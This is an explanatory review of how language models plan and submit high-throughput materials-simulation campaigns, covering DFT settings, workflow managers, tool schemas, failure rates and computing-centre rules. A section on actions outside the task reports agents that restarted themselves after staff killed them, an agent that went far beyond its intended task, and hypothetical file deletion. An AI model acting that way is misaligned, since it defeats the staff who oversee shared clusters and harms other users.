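# Separating planning from execution when language models coordinate high-throughput simulations

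## High-throughput simulation and the decisions it requires

In high-throughput simulation, scientists run the same kind of computer calculation on hundreds or thousands of materials and compare the results. A set of calculations that serves one question is called a campaign. The question might be which of several thousand crystals has the right electronic properties for a solar cell, or which porous solid takes up the most water from dry air. Campaigns can grow to tens of thousands of materials and hundreds of thousands of calculations, according to *Accurate and efficient protocols for high-throughput first-principles materials simulations* (de Miranda Nascimento, dos Santos and colleagues, 2025). They run on supercomputers that many research groups share.

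Since about 2023, a growing number of groups have connected large language models to the software that runs these campaigns. A scientist types a request in ordinary English, and the language model turns it into a list of calculations. In some systems the model also picks the numerical settings, writes the input files and submits the jobs, while in others conventional software does most of this work. Comparing these designs requires knowing what the calculations consist of and what choices are needed to set them up.

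### What a simulation takes in and returns

Density functional theory (DFT) is the standard quantum-mechanical method for computing the energy and electronic structure of a material. The user gives a DFT code a file of settings and a crystal structure, which specifies the shape of the repeating cell and the element and position of every atom in it. The code returns the total energy, the forces on the atoms, the distribution of the electrons (the charge density) and the energies that electrons in the material can have. Those electron energies give the band gap, the energy difference between the highest filled state and the lowest empty one, which distinguishes metals from semiconductors and insulators.

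The calculation is circular because the charge density determines the forces on the electrons, and those forces determine the charge density. *A Practitioner's Guide to Materials Theory and Computation* (Yang, 2026) describes the usual remedy, the self-consistency loop. The code guesses a density, solves the equations for it, and compares the resulting density with the guess. It then blends the two and repeats the process until the difference falls below a convergence threshold that the user chooses. Sometimes the loop never converges, and the job fails.

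The result also depends on several other settings, called simulation parameters. The functional is the approximate formula for the part of the electrons' interaction that nobody can compute exactly. Yang counts more than 200 functionals and notes that one common family, the generalised gradient approximations, gives reliable crystal structures but poor band gaps. A pseudopotential replaces the steep pull of the nucleus and its inner electrons with a smoother one, so that the code has to describe only the outer electrons in detail. Most codes for crystals build the electrons' wavefunctions by adding up plane waves. They keep every wave whose kinetic energy, ħ²|k + G|²/2m, does not exceed a chosen energy cut-off, where m is the electron's mass and G labels the wave. The wavevector k varies continuously in a real crystal, but a computer can sample it only at a finite set of values, called the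 k-point grid. Raising the cut-off or refining the grid generally makes the result more precise but takes more computing time.

These settings also interact, which makes them hard to choose by rule of thumb. In a metal, the occupation of electron states drops abruptly at one energy, and a coarse k-point grid handles the drop badly. Codes therefore smooth it, a technique known as smearing. De Miranda Nascimento and colleagues tested combinations of grid and smearing on a metallic, two-dimensional form of molybdenum disulphide. With very little smearing, coarse grids gave essentially random forces, and the values settled only on grids finer than about 50 × 50. With heavy smearing, even coarse grids agreed with one another, but on an incorrect value. In both cases the output looks ordinary. The two errors can also cancel by chance, so the group measured them separately, running 91 calculations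 for each metal and 28 for each insulator across a set of 269 structures. They used the results to set defaults for different trade-offs between precision and computing time. Good settings therefore take a fair amount of testing, and a person or program that picks them afresh for each material discards that work.

Some campaigns use interatomic potentials instead of DFT. An interatomic potential is a function that gives the energy and forces directly from atomic positions, without solving for the electrons, and it takes far less computation to evaluate. Some potentials are formulas with fitted constants, and others come from machine learning. *A Python workflow definition for computational materials design* (Janssen, George and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers generate a reference set of electronic-structure calculations, fit a machine-learned potential to it, and then validate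 the potential in atomistic simulations.

Monte Carlo adsorption simulation uses such potentials to estimate how much gas or vapour a porous solid holds at a given temperature and pressure. The program repeatedly tries a random insertion, removal or move of a gas molecule, accepts or rejects it with a probability that depends largely on the change in energy, and averages the number of molecules present. Pham, Tummalapalli and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Orchestration for High-Throughput Materials Screening on a Leadership-Class System*, used this method to screen metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals of metal atoms and organic linkers, for harvesting water from air. They computed each framework's water uptake at 60% and 10% relative humidity and ranked the frameworks by the difference. The settings for these simulations include the temperature, the pressures, the potentials and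 the number of Monte Carlo cycles, which was two million in the production runs.

### A running example: the band gaps of 3,000 spinels

*The HTC-Claw* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scientist who wants the band gaps of 3,000 spinels, crystals with the same atomic arrangement as the mineral MgAl₂O₄. Each structure needs three DFT calculations in a fixed order, so the campaign requires 9,000 jobs.

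| Calculation | What the code does | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxation | Shifts the atoms and adjusts the cell until the forces nearly vanish | The relaxed structure |
| Static calculation | Holds the atoms still and finds the self-consistent charge density | The converged charge density |
| Band structure | Keeps that density fixed and computes electron energies along chosen lines of k-points | The electron energies, and from them the band gap |

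A handoff passes a result from one calculation to the next, which involves more than copying a file. A charge density is specific to the structure, functional, pseudopotentials and cut-off used to compute it, so the band-structure job has to repeat the choices made for the static calculation. Likewise, the scientist can rank the band gaps of 3,000 materials only if all 3,000 chains used the same functional and reached similar precision. The chains are otherwise independent, which makes the problem suitable for a supercomputer. All 3,000 relaxations could in principle run at once, though each step within a chain must wait for the one before it.

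### Clusters and the software that already ran them

A supercomputer of this kind is a cluster of separate computers, called nodes. Users run programs on the nodes by writing a job script, a short text file that requests a number of nodes for a stated time and lists the commands to run. The scheduler, a program such as Slurm, places the job in a queue, starts it when enough nodes are free, and stops it if it exceeds the requested time. Each project also has an allocation, a budget of node-hours, where one node-hour is the use of one node for one hour. In the battery-electrolyte campaign described in *Colmena* (Ward, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2021), the quantum-chemistry calculations for a single molecule typically took six node-hours. At that rate, 3,000 molecules would take 18,000 node-hours, and a mistake in a setting common to all the calculations could waste all of that time.

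Since before language models arrived, workflow managers such as AiiDA, FireWorks, jobflow and Parsl have run linked calculations and recorded their state, so nobody has to submit 9,000 jobs by hand. Janssen and colleagues explain that several of these managers represent a workflow as a graph whose nodes are the steps and whose edges are the data passed between them. Given such a graph for the spinels, a workflow manager can run each calculation on the cluster, pass the relaxed structure to the static calculation and store the results. AiiDA also saves checkpoints, handles certain errors, reuses earlier results and records in a database where every value came from.

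Libraries of ready-made procedures sit on top of the managers. Yang's example is atomate2, which offers 28 workflows for common material properties. Its workflow for phonons, the vibrations of a crystal, generates slightly distorted copies of a structure, sends them to a DFT code to obtain forces, and calculates the vibrational frequencies from those forces. Another workflow runs the whole phonon procedure at three volumes to find how the frequencies shift as the crystal expands. Experts wrote the scientific logic, following published methods, and later users can reuse it.

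Automatic job submission mostly predates language-model systems, though accounts of these systems sometimes present it as an advance. Workflow managers left the choice of procedure to people. *Computational materials agents* (2026), a review of language-model systems in the field, notes that designing and adapting workflows still takes considerable expertise and judgement. *Employing Artificial Intelligence to Steer Exascale Workflows with Colmena* (Ward, Pauloski and colleagues, 2024) observes that many workflow engines also required the user to define the entire graph before anything ran. This is awkward when early results should influence later calculations.

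Colmena, a Python library from Argonne National Laboratory and its partners, was one answer to that difficulty and a predecessor of the designs discussed here. A Colmena application has two main parts, which the documentation page Colmena's *Design* calls the "Thinker" and the "Doer". The Thinker decides which computations to perform. The Doer, also known as the Task Server, accepts its requests, passes them to a workflow engine such as Parsl and returns the results. In the 2021 application, the Thinker had to find molecules with a high ionisation potential among 100,000 candidates. It used an ensemble of neural networks to predict which ones deserved a full quantum-chemistry calculation, and it retrained the networks as results came in. The developers reported finding good molecules at 100 times the rate of an unguided search. The Thinker was ordinary code that the user wrote, with no language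 model involved. Separating planning from execution is therefore an established idea in scientific computing, and the new element is the use of a language model as the planner.

### Tool calls and the Model Context Protocol

A Thinker requests work by sending the name of a function and its arguments. Language models now do nearly the same thing in a tool call. The model writes a structured request that names a function and gives its arguments, and other software runs the function and returns the result. The model only produces text, so nothing happens on the cluster until another program accepts that text and acts on it.

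The Model Context Protocol is a common format for these exchanges. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026). In the protocol's specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025), a host is the application that contains the model, a server is a program that offers tools and data, and a client connects the host to a server. Every tool has a unique name and a schema, which is a formal description of the arguments the tool accepts. A sample request in the 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) contains little more than a method ("tools/call"), a tool name ("search") and one argument, the word to search for.

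For simulation work the schema deserves the most attention, because it determines what the model can influence. If a tool that relaxes a spinel takes only the material's identifier as an argument, the model can choose only which spinel to relax. An argument for the energy cut-off would also let it control a numerical setting, and a free-text field for the job script would let it control what the cluster runs. The July 2026 version of the protocol allows finer distinctions, since input schemas may now contain alternatives and conditions. A tool could, for instance, accept a smearing width only when another argument marks the material as a metal. A schema check catches missing or forbidden arguments, but it doesn't catch a poor choice among the permitted values.

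The same version has an extension for slow work, such as a job that may wait hours in a queue. A server can answer a call with a task handle, which the client then uses to check on the task or cancel it. The current tools specification from Model Context Protocol (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them by itself. It recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but does not prescribe how. No one can sensibly approve 9,000 calls one at a time, so in a campaign each approval has to cover more than a single call.

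### Three kinds of decision

The spinel campaign requires three kinds of choices. The first is what to compute, namely which structures count as spinels, which property to report, and which calculations to run in which order. The second is the calculation settings, from the functional to the convergence threshold. The third is the machine resources, such as the number of nodes per job, the time limits and how many jobs to submit together. A request for "the band gaps of all spinels" settles only some of these choices. *Computational materials agents* lists what such a request may leave open, including the source of the structures, the level of approximation, the convergence target and the acceptable error.

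It helps to keep the three apart because mistakes in them come to light differently. A chemist can read a list of materials and calculations and notice that a group of compounds is missing. A poor resource request tends to show up soon, when a job runs out of time or memory, or later, when the node-hours used turn out to be unexpectedly high. A poor setting may go unnoticed, because the job finishes normally and returns a band gap.

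They are not fully independent, however. When Pham and colleagues tested how their system scaled, they cut each simulation from two million Monte Carlo cycles to 50,000 so that all 5,591 frameworks would finish on eight nodes within the time limit. They disclosed the change and made it only for benchmarking, but it shows how a limit on machine time can lead researchers to change a setting that affects the physics.

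These distinctions let us define the two layers by the decisions each one makes. The planning layer, which usually includes the model, decides which procedures run on which materials and in what order. The execution layer is the conventional software that turns an approved plan into input files and jobs, submits the jobs, collects the results and manages machine resources. Settings can belong to either layer. They can be built into a workflow module, which is a tested, predefined procedure for one kind of calculation with declared inputs, outputs and permitted settings. The module's designers can then let the planner choose a few of the settings or none.

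Published systems separate planning from execution in different places, even when they use the same terms. Pham and colleagues call their architecture "planner-executor", but their executors are also language-model agents. The planner divides up the work, the executors issue the tool calls, and Parsl, which is conventional software, handles the scheduling. The user's prompt specified the temperature, humidity levels and number of cycles. In Colmena, the Thinker selects the tasks and divides the machine among them, so part of the resource decision belongs to the planner. *Computational materials agents* describes further arrangements. In GENIUS, a system for the DFT code Quantum ESPRESSO, a recommendation program supplies a template and the model selects from the parameters it suggests. A framework by Vriza and colleagues assigns one agent to writing simulation inputs and another to running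 jobs on the cluster. MatClaw leaves the most to the model, which writes Python code that calls materials libraries and remote cluster workflows directly, so a single script can contain all three kinds of decision.

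## What goes wrong when a language model writes inputs and submits jobs

A model that writes its own input files and job scripts can get any of the three kinds of decision wrong. Some jobs then crash. Others finish normally but return a result that is wrong or not comparable with the rest, which is called a silent error. Some return a good result but use far more node-hours than needed. A model with access to a terminal can also do things outside its task, such as deleting files.

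Crashes are the easiest failures to count, but silent errors are probably the most harmful in a campaign that ranks thousands of materials, because the wrong results are ranked alongside the correct ones.

### Jobs that crash

Suppose the model's input file for the first spinel relaxation includes a keyword that the DFT code doesn't have, or points to a pseudopotential file that doesn't exist. The code stops within seconds, and the log usually shows why. Such mistakes are common. *LatticeMind* (Vegh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models plan multistage DFT calculations and write the input files. Three models wrote inputs for RESCU, one of the DFT codes in the study. Only 37.9% of those inputs followed the code's rules before an automatic clean-up, even though the models could search the documentation.

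Language models also make errors in job scripts. The US National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) warns users about AI tools that make up Slurm options, guess the names of installed software, or write scripts that need graphics processors without requesting them properly. NERSC calls these "common failure modes, not rare edge cases", but this is staff advice, not a measured rate.

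A crash does less harm than the other failures, but it still wastes time and computing resources. The job may wait for hours in the queue and then fail on its first line. Dawson, Beal and colleagues (2026) argue in *LARA-HPC* that this delay rules out the trial-and-error approach that works well enough on a local workstation. Not all crashes happen early. Vegh and colleagues cite an older study of job records from eight large computing systems, which found that a failed job often consumes more resources than a successful one.

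Campaigns without a language model also lose many jobs. The best-documented example is MC3D, a database of relaxed crystal structures built with AiiDA workflows. Huber, Minotakis and colleagues (2025) report in *MC3D* that 67.4% of the workflows finished on the first run, 14.5% needed one restart, 3.0% needed two and 0.6% needed three or more. The remaining 14.5% never finished. Automatic error handling therefore rescued slightly more than half of the workflows that failed at first. Vegh and colleagues collected results from two other campaigns, and the rates vary widely.

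| Campaign | Size | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MC3D, inorganic crystals | 38,739 structures | 67.4% finished at the first execution, 85.5% in the end |
| Reactive molecular fragments | More than 12,000 calculations | Automatic error correction cut failures from 25.1% to 1.2% |
| New transition-metal complexes | 6,336 relaxations | 22% finished with a valid structure |

These rates are not directly comparable with a language model's success rate, because in MC3D a fixed protocol derived every setting from the crystal structure, so nobody could mistype a keyword. Most of the errors arose because the atomic positions or the electronic structure had not converged when the code reached its maximum number of iterations, which can happen even with a correct input file. MC3D also left out the lanthanides and actinides, partly because calculations on them fail so often. In a campaign run by a language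 model, these numerical difficulties will occur in addition to the model's own mistakes.

The MC3D error handlers could change numerical settings that help a calculation converge, such as how strongly the code blends each new charge density with the old one, but they never changed the physical parameters. A language model fixing a crashed job has no such restriction unless someone imposes one. It could switch to another functional, and the job might then finish, but its result would no longer be comparable with the others.

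### Jobs that finish with silent errors

Suppose a scientist wants to rank two spinels, A and B, by formation energy, the energy of the crystal relative to its separate elements. A more negative value means a more strongly bound crystal. The numbers below are illustrative, in electronvolts (eV) per atom.

| | Functional 1 | Functional 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Material A | −2.50 | −2.59 |
| Material B | −2.46 | −2.54 |

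A lies below B by 0.04 eV per atom with functional 1 and by 0.05 eV per atom with functional 2. The energies differ between functionals, but A ranks first with both. Suppose the model picks functional 1 for A and functional 2 for B. The scientist then compares −2.50 eV per atom for A with −2.54 for B and wrongly concludes that B ranks first by 0.04 eV per atom, even though both calculations converged and each setting is defensible on its own.

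A cut-off that is too low can cause the same problem, because the computed total energy generally falls as the cut-off rises, until it levels off. Suppose every calculation uses functional 1, but A's cut-off is too low and its energy comes out 0.06 eV per atom too high, while B and the reference elements have adequate cut-offs. A's formation energy is then −2.44 eV instead of −2.50, and A again falls behind B. Slurm's records wouldn't reveal either mistake, because they show only that both jobs completed.

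Dawson and colleagues give a real example of the same weakness, the atomisation energy of a molecule, which is the energy needed to pull it apart into atoms. Computing it takes one calculation for the molecule and others for the isolated atoms, all with the same functional and consistent numerical settings. Even switching to another family of pseudopotentials can change the answer appreciably.

People make such mistakes too. Huber and colleagues note that databases do not always use the same setup for every material, and that the resulting discrepancies make it harder to train accurate machine-learning models on the data. A language model that chooses new settings for each material creates the same inconsistency within a single campaign.

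*TritonDFT* (Hu, Talit and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 68 crystals of ten types. Each model chose the settings for a relaxation with Quantum ESPRESSO, and the researchers compared the energy with the result of a very strict calculation set up by human experts. GPT 5.2 did best, with energies within 20 meV per atom (0.02 eV) of the reference in 70.5% of cases and within 1 meV in 47.1%. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro were 59.6% and 14.9%. Claude Opus 4.5 reached only 9.0% even at the looser tolerance, because it tended to choose settings that used too little computation. The misses include both runs that failed outright and runs that finished with an inaccurate energy, and the pass rates do not separate the two.

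A pass at 20 meV doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. If one material's energy is 20 meV too high and another's is 20 meV too low, their order can be reversed when their true energies differ by less than 40 meV.

The same test gives clearer evidence of silent errors in the choice of physics. Of the 68 crystals, 39 needed at least one special setting. Magnetic materials need spin polarisation, which lets electrons of opposite spin arrange themselves differently. Some compounds need a Hubbard U, a correction for electrons that stay close to one atom, and others need a term for the weak van der Waals attraction between layers. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, met these requirements 53.8% of the time, and only the two Gemini models recognised any case that needed the van der Waals term.

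If a model leaves out spin polarisation, the code usually still runs, but it treats the magnetic material as non-magnetic and returns the energy of a state the material does not adopt. Every model passed fewer than 6% of cases on magnetic materials. Many spinels contain iron, cobalt or manganese, so a model that chose its own settings for the 3,000 spinels would often face this problem.

### How errors build up over a campaign

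Each spinel passes through three calculations, and an error in any one of them can spoil the band gap. Suppose the model sets up each stage correctly 98% of the time. The chance that all three stages are right is

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.941

or 94.1%. The other 5.9% of 3,000 chains comes to about 176 faulty chains. At 95% per stage, the number rises to about 428. To expect fewer than one faulty chain in the whole campaign, the model would need to get each stage right about 99.99% of the time. Dawson and colleagues make a similar point in words when they say that a success rate such as 95% is not enough on a supercomputer.

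This arithmetic assumes that the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one spinel doesn't change the chance of a mistake on the next. If so, there would nearly always be between about 150 and 200 faulty chains, scattered through the results. Checking 20 chains at random would find at least one faulty chain about 70% of the time, but those outside the sample would remain undetected.

A wrong choice has a different effect when it is repeated across materials. Suppose the model writes one template for each of the three stages and all 3,000 spinels use them. If each template has a 98% chance of being right, there is a 94.1% chance that no chain is faulty and a 5.9% chance that every chain is, so the average is still 176 faulty chains. The error is easier to find, because an expert can inspect three templates, and it may do less harm to a ranking if it shifts all the materials by similar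 amounts. But it can also waste the entire allocation. In practice, a repeated mistake may well affect a whole group of materials, such as every magnetic spinel, and bias the ranking for or against that group.

The 98% figure is an assumption, and measured success rates on chained calculations are much lower. Vegh and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, 23 tasks for RESCU and repeated each one three times. The model had to write everything in one attempt, without any checks or repairs. A run passed only if it produced the required files, linked the stages properly and gave the expected numerical result. None of the 69 runs passed. When the model also had the RESCU documentation, one run passed (1.4%). The most common faults included missing or unlinked stages, malformed crystal structures, non-existent input fields, missing pseudopotentials and failures to pass the charge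 density between stages.

RESCU is much less common than VASP, so the model had probably seen few examples of its input files. The group therefore tried 19 tasks in VASP, again with one attempt each, and applied an easier test that only required the inputs to run to completion. Seven of the 19 did, with or without documentation. Thirteen of the tasks were dependency chains that required a charge-density handoff, which the model never set up correctly.

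A few of these chains ran anyway, because the inputs set each stage to start from scratch. This wastes node-hours and can also give a wrong answer, since the lines of k-points used for a band structure are too uneven a sample for computing the density. The model's familiarity with VASP evidently helped it with single calculations but not with connecting them.

We can learn little from these baselines about the best that language models can do. GPT-5.4-mini is small, the researchers ran it on a quick reasoning setting, and they deliberately weighted the RESCU tasks towards difficult multistage cases. An agent in practical use would normally see the error messages and try again. The same model passed all 69 RESCU runs once the researchers added a workflow contract, validators and a way to repair rejected files, so its score of zero was due as much to the lack of this support as to the limits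 of its knowledge. Vegh and colleagues expect larger models to narrow the gap without closing it, but they did not test any of the largest ones.

Other 2026 results with stronger models are better but still well below 98%. Hu and colleagues included leading models from late 2025 in their tests. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a 53% success rate for the best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6. Neither study measured the density handoff separately, so it is unclear how much of that weakness a stronger model would overcome.

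### Jobs that waste allocation

A model can also choose settings that are much stricter than the question requires. The result is then accurate, and the mistake shows only in the computing time used. GPT 5.2 had the highest pass rates in the study by Hu and colleagues, but much of its accuracy apparently came from using more computing time. When the target was 20 meV per atom, its calculations took on average 14.29 times as much computing time as the best settings that experts had found. For the 1 meV target, the ratio was 4.23.

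Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 9,000 spinel calculations would need one node-hour with suitable settings. At 14.29 times the computing time, the campaign would grow from 9,000 node-hours to almost 129,000, though the ratio for spinels might differ. Hu and colleagues found that the waste is partly avoidable. When they had GPT 5.2 estimate the accuracy and computing time of its settings and revise them before running anything, the computing time fell by up to a factor of 4.1 on the materials they examined.

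Language models can also waste processor time. A DFT job can divide its work among a node's cores in several ways, and the best division depends on the material and the number of k-points. Hu and colleagues compared each model's choice with a default launch on 16, 32 and 64 cores. Jobs ran about 15 to 16% faster than the default with Claude Opus 4.5's choices, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices reduced the speed by 21 to 44%. The weaker models tended to use too many processes for small systems or to divide the k-points into uneven groups.

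Such inefficiencies also matter to other users because DFT takes up so much supercomputer time. Vegh and colleagues cite figures showing that one DFT package accounted for about 20% of the 57 million compute hours used at NERSC in 2023.

Documented cases of agents wasting cluster time are harder to find than benchmark results, and they come mostly from the staff who run the machines. Slides from the University of Surrey (2026) list harmful patterns that staff observed on a cluster. Several simultaneous processes queried the state of the Slurm queue ten times a second, which overloaded the scheduler's control program. Other programs repeatedly checked whether files existed to track progress, which overloaded the file system. In one case, 477 copies of a command that lists running processes were active at the same time. The presentation concerns "hybrid human/AI behaviour", so agents may not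 be responsible for all of this.

The *AI agent guide* for LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, warns of agents that submit jobs, start runaway loops or query Slurm aggressively. A draft version of the guide bans tools that check Slurm every few seconds instead of every few minutes. According to the draft, such tools have caused accidents, and LUMI has blocked users until they could show that they had corrected their software. The draft does not say whether any of those tools were AI agents. An ordinary script can make the same mistake, but an agent running a campaign of 9,000 jobs has many reasons to check the queue, and the extra load affects everyone who shares the scheduler.

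### Actions outside the task

An agent that can run any command has the same permissions as the user who started it. If the spinel campaign filled its disk quota after the static calculations, an agent trying to make room might, without being asked, delete the large charge-density files before the band-structure jobs had read them. The campaign would then have to repeat thousands of calculations. USC's *AI Coding Agents* warns that on a shared cluster, one wrong command can remove the wrong directory or slow down a login node, the shared computer where hundreds of people edit files and submit jobs.

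The University of Surrey slides report that some agents in operation repaired themselves. When someone killed their tasks, the tasks came back at once, which made it hard for staff to isolate the source of a problem. In 2026, Scientific American reported on an AI agent that went far beyond its intended task during a developer's tests.

An agent's speed makes these actions harder to prevent. Purdue University's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette* points out that an agent can issue commands faster than a person can read them. A user watching the terminal may therefore see a mistake only after it has happened.

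### What computing centres allow

NERSC, LUMI and Purdue University all hold users accountable for whatever their agents do, but they differ on how much an agent may do alone.

The University of Arizona's *Agentic AI* policy is the strictest of those covered here. It forbids agents to create, submit or change jobs without the user's explicit approval. It also prohibits unattended agents, autonomous iterative workflows and agents that start other agents, but permits supervised coding assistants. NERSC accepts agents as assistants that a user directs, and recommends a mode in which the agent can write files only inside one working directory. USC lets researchers run the coding agents Claude Code and Codex behind its own safety layer.

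Some rules restrict where the agent runs or sends data. Clemson University's *AI Code Assistants on Palmetto* requires users to start these tools inside a Slurm allocation on a compute node, never on a login node. Fred Hutch, a cancer research centre in Seattle, forbids any AI tool on its cluster that sends prompts or data to outside servers. That would exclude most commercial models, which run on their developers' machines. A group there would have to use a locally installed model or do its planning away from the cluster.

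Users who had to approve each job in a large campaign could also develop what NERSC calls "approval fatigue", in which they receive so many routine requests that they stop reading them. NERSC recommends combining approvals with a sandbox, which enforces limits on the files and networks the agent can reach, so that the agent has to ask only when it needs to exceed those limits.

Writing the limits into the prompt does not replace enforcing them in code. The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* states that safeguards contained only in prompts or agent instructions do not count as human oversight. An instruction such as "never use more than 500 node-hours" would rightly not count, because the model may ignore or misread it. A program that adds up the requested node-hours can refuse to submit a job that would exceed the limit.

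## Building the workflow modules and deciding what the model may set

Code can enforce limits on simulation parameters as well as node-hours, because the model can set only what a module's fields allow. The people who build a workflow module therefore have to decide who or what supplies the value for each setting.

### Five degrees of freedom

For a module that relaxes spinels, the designers can accept anything from a name to a complete program.

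| What the model supplies | Example | What this prevents | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A module's name and a material | "Relax MgAl₂O₄" | All wrong settings except those built into the module | Any study that needs other settings |
| A choice from listed options | One of two functionals | Invented keywords and untested methods | Methods that nobody has listed yet |
| A number within bounds | A force threshold between 0.02 and 0.05 eV/Å | Absurd values | Equal precision across materials, unless one value applies to all of them |
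| A free input file | Every setting of the DFT code | Commands outside the DFT code | Any assurance that the settings are sensible or that successive stages match |
| Free code | A script that prepares and submits the jobs | Nothing by itself | Nearly all control over settings and jobs, in return for tasks that no module covers |

Designers can tie other settings to each option in a list. For example, when the model chooses a functional, the workflow can also select the matching pseudopotentials, so the model cannot mismatch them. Bounds protect less, because a permitted value can still be a poor one.

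Software can also check a free-form input file. Vegh and colleagues built validators that list the allowed fields, the type of value each takes, and common alternative names, which they convert to the names the DFT code uses. Such a check would reject the word "high" as a cut-off but accept a number that is far too low.

In *Reliability by Architecture*, Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026) measured the difference between valid and correct inputs in another field, underground carbon dioxide storage. Their system prepares simulations for GEOS, an open-source simulator, and they made 80 attempts at two flow problems. The model wrote structurally valid inputs in 5 of 20 attempts without reference material, and in 20 of 20 with current documentation, working examples and construction instructions. But a simulation was accepted only if it ran, passed the physics checks and matched the request.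 All 20 attempts met that standard only when conventional code prepared the entire input by rule.

In that design, the model extracts the requested values from the user's text and writes only the components that no rule covers. Code converts the units, links the parts of the input and calculates dependent quantities, such as the initial underground pressure, which it works out from the density of the chosen fluid so that the model never has to estimate it. The test was narrow, covering only two problems, and a request outside the rules would still depend on what the model writes.

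### A library of workflows with free settings

A design can limit the model's choice of procedure while leaving it a lot of freedom over the settings. Xia, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *An Agentic Framework for Autonomous Materials Computation*, built such a system for VASP. The user supplies the crystal structure, the pseudopotentials and the k-point grid. The model picks a workflow from a predefined library that lists each workflow's scientific purpose, steps and required components. At each step, a prompt template gives the model background knowledge, earlier results and the required output format, and the model writes the remaining VASP settings. Fixed components extract its answer, write the input file and run the calculation.

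The team tested six models, with and without this framework, on 80 tasks: 40 relaxations, 24 band structures, 10 adsorption energies and 6 transition states. A transition state is the highest-energy arrangement of atoms along a reaction's easiest route. Completion rates rose for all six models. GPT-4o's rose from 66.46% to 97.92%, and its accuracy score rose from 45.74% to 73.07%. With the framework, average accuracy exceeded 95% for relaxations and 80% for band structures and adsorption energies, but stayed low for transition states.

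For a band gap, the accuracy score is the smaller of the predicted and reference values divided by the larger, so a prediction of 1.0 eV for a true gap of 1.25 eV scores 80%. An average of 80% therefore doesn't mean that 80% of the answers were correct. Every gap could be wrong by a fifth, which would put many spinels with similar gaps in the wrong order.

The failures that Xia and colleagues describe all concern the settings file, which they left open for the models to set. Models omitted the keywords that switch on a hybrid functional, invented keywords that VASP does not have, and combined incompatible values. In transition-state tasks, some let the cell change shape while relaxing the start and end points of the reaction. The two cells then no longer matched, so the software could not interpolate between them. A module could rule out this last error by fixing one keyword, but the study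 did not try that. Its framework also changed the prompts and the output format along with the procedure, so the results do not show how much the library contributed.

### HTC-Claw and its numbered modules

HTC-Claw, the source of the spinel example, gives the planner a set of numbered modules. Zeng and colleagues describe three layers. The top layer receives the user's request as text, uploaded files or a call from another program. The middle layer makes the decisions and runs on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for general-purpose agents. The bottom layer contains the modules, which give VASP, Slurm and other software a common interface.

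The middle layer divides the work among several components, and a central orchestrator passes requests between them. When a user asks for the band gaps of all spinels, the intent-understanding agent identifies the material type and the property. The task-planning agent looks up spinel and inverse-spinel structures in a database and builds a chain of modules for each one. Module 101 relaxes the structure, Module 102 runs the static calculation, and Module 401 computes the band structure. The scheduler groups the tasks by module and submits them to the cluster in batches. The result-analysis agent then extracts the band gaps, ranks the materials and draws plots.

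A fifth component, the dynamic workflow controller, can start further rounds of calculations. Zeng and colleagues illustrate it with a search for spinels that remain metallic under 2% strain. The first round relaxes the candidates and computes their elastic constants (Module 601) and electronic structures. The system then discards the mechanically unstable candidates, applies the strain to the rest and recomputes their electronic structures.

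The stability test printed for this example requires C₁₁ > 0, C₆₆ > 0 and C₁₁C₂₂ > C₁₂², where the Cs are elastic constants. These are conditions for a two-dimensional sheet. A cubic crystal, such as an ideal spinel, must also satisfy C₁₁ + 2C₁₂ > 0. Few real materials would fail only that condition, so the omission may do no harm here. But a module that contained the same formula would apply the incomplete test to every candidate, which is why fixed procedures need expert review.

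Zeng and colleagues claim that separating the scheduling system from the modules "effectively mitigates" wrong settings caused by hallucination. This is plausible, because a planner that writes only "101, 102, 401" cannot invent a VASP keyword. However, they did not measure the effect. They report no count of wrong settings with and without the modules, and no comparison with reference energies.

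They also don't list the fields that each module accepts. The intent-understanding agent extracts "computational parameters" from the request, and the controller decides how to adjust task parameters between rounds. So the model may influence the settings more than a chain of module numbers suggests.

The paper's one quantitative comparison is of the user's time. Zeng and colleagues estimate that 3,000 spinels would take about three days of manual work, against two minutes with HTC-Claw. They assume that a person needs one minute to prepare each structure, 10 seconds to submit it and 30 seconds to process the result. That comes to 50, 8.3 and 25 hours, although their table gives about five hours for submission. The manual figure is for a person who handles every structure individually, without a workflow manager.

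### Agent skills

HTC-Claw builds on an earlier design from *Automating Computational Chemistry Workflows via OpenClaw and Domain-Specific Skills* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026). In that design, a skill is a package of instructions, templates and checks for a particular piece of software, which OpenClaw loads into the model's context when a task needs it. One skill turns the user's request into a manifest that lists stages, dependencies, inputs, expected outputs and validation conditions. Domain skills give instructions for using programs such as VASP or the molecular dynamics code LAMMPS. Another skill converts the model's planned tasks into job descriptions for DPDispatcher, a program that submits and monitors jobs under Slurm and other schedulers.

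Ding and colleagues separated these parts mainly so that a group could replace or add one without redesigning the agent, rather than to restrict the model. The model reads the skill as guidance, considers the state of the task and decides on the next action itself.

They demonstrated the system by simulating the burning of methane. The agent optimised the molecules, packed 50 methane and 100 oxygen molecules into a box, heated the mixture to 3,000 K, simulated one nanosecond of motion and extracted the reactions. In the run they document in detail, the first molecular dynamics job failed because the software environment did not activate properly. The agent read the logs, revised the script that launched the program, reset DPDispatcher and resumed. A model limited to module names could not have made that repair, but it also could not have damaged the script.

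The demonstration provides little evidence of how well the model chooses settings, because the request already specified the functional, density, temperature and time step. Ding and colleagues checked that the submitted inputs agreed with their earlier published protocol. They report repeated successful runs but no success rate. The language-model calls in the documented run cost about $7.60.

### Four ways to fix a numerical setting

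Each module needs values for its cut-off, k-point grid and smearing, whatever the planner is allowed to choose. These values can come from a standard protocol, a rule applied to the structure, a convergence test or the language model.

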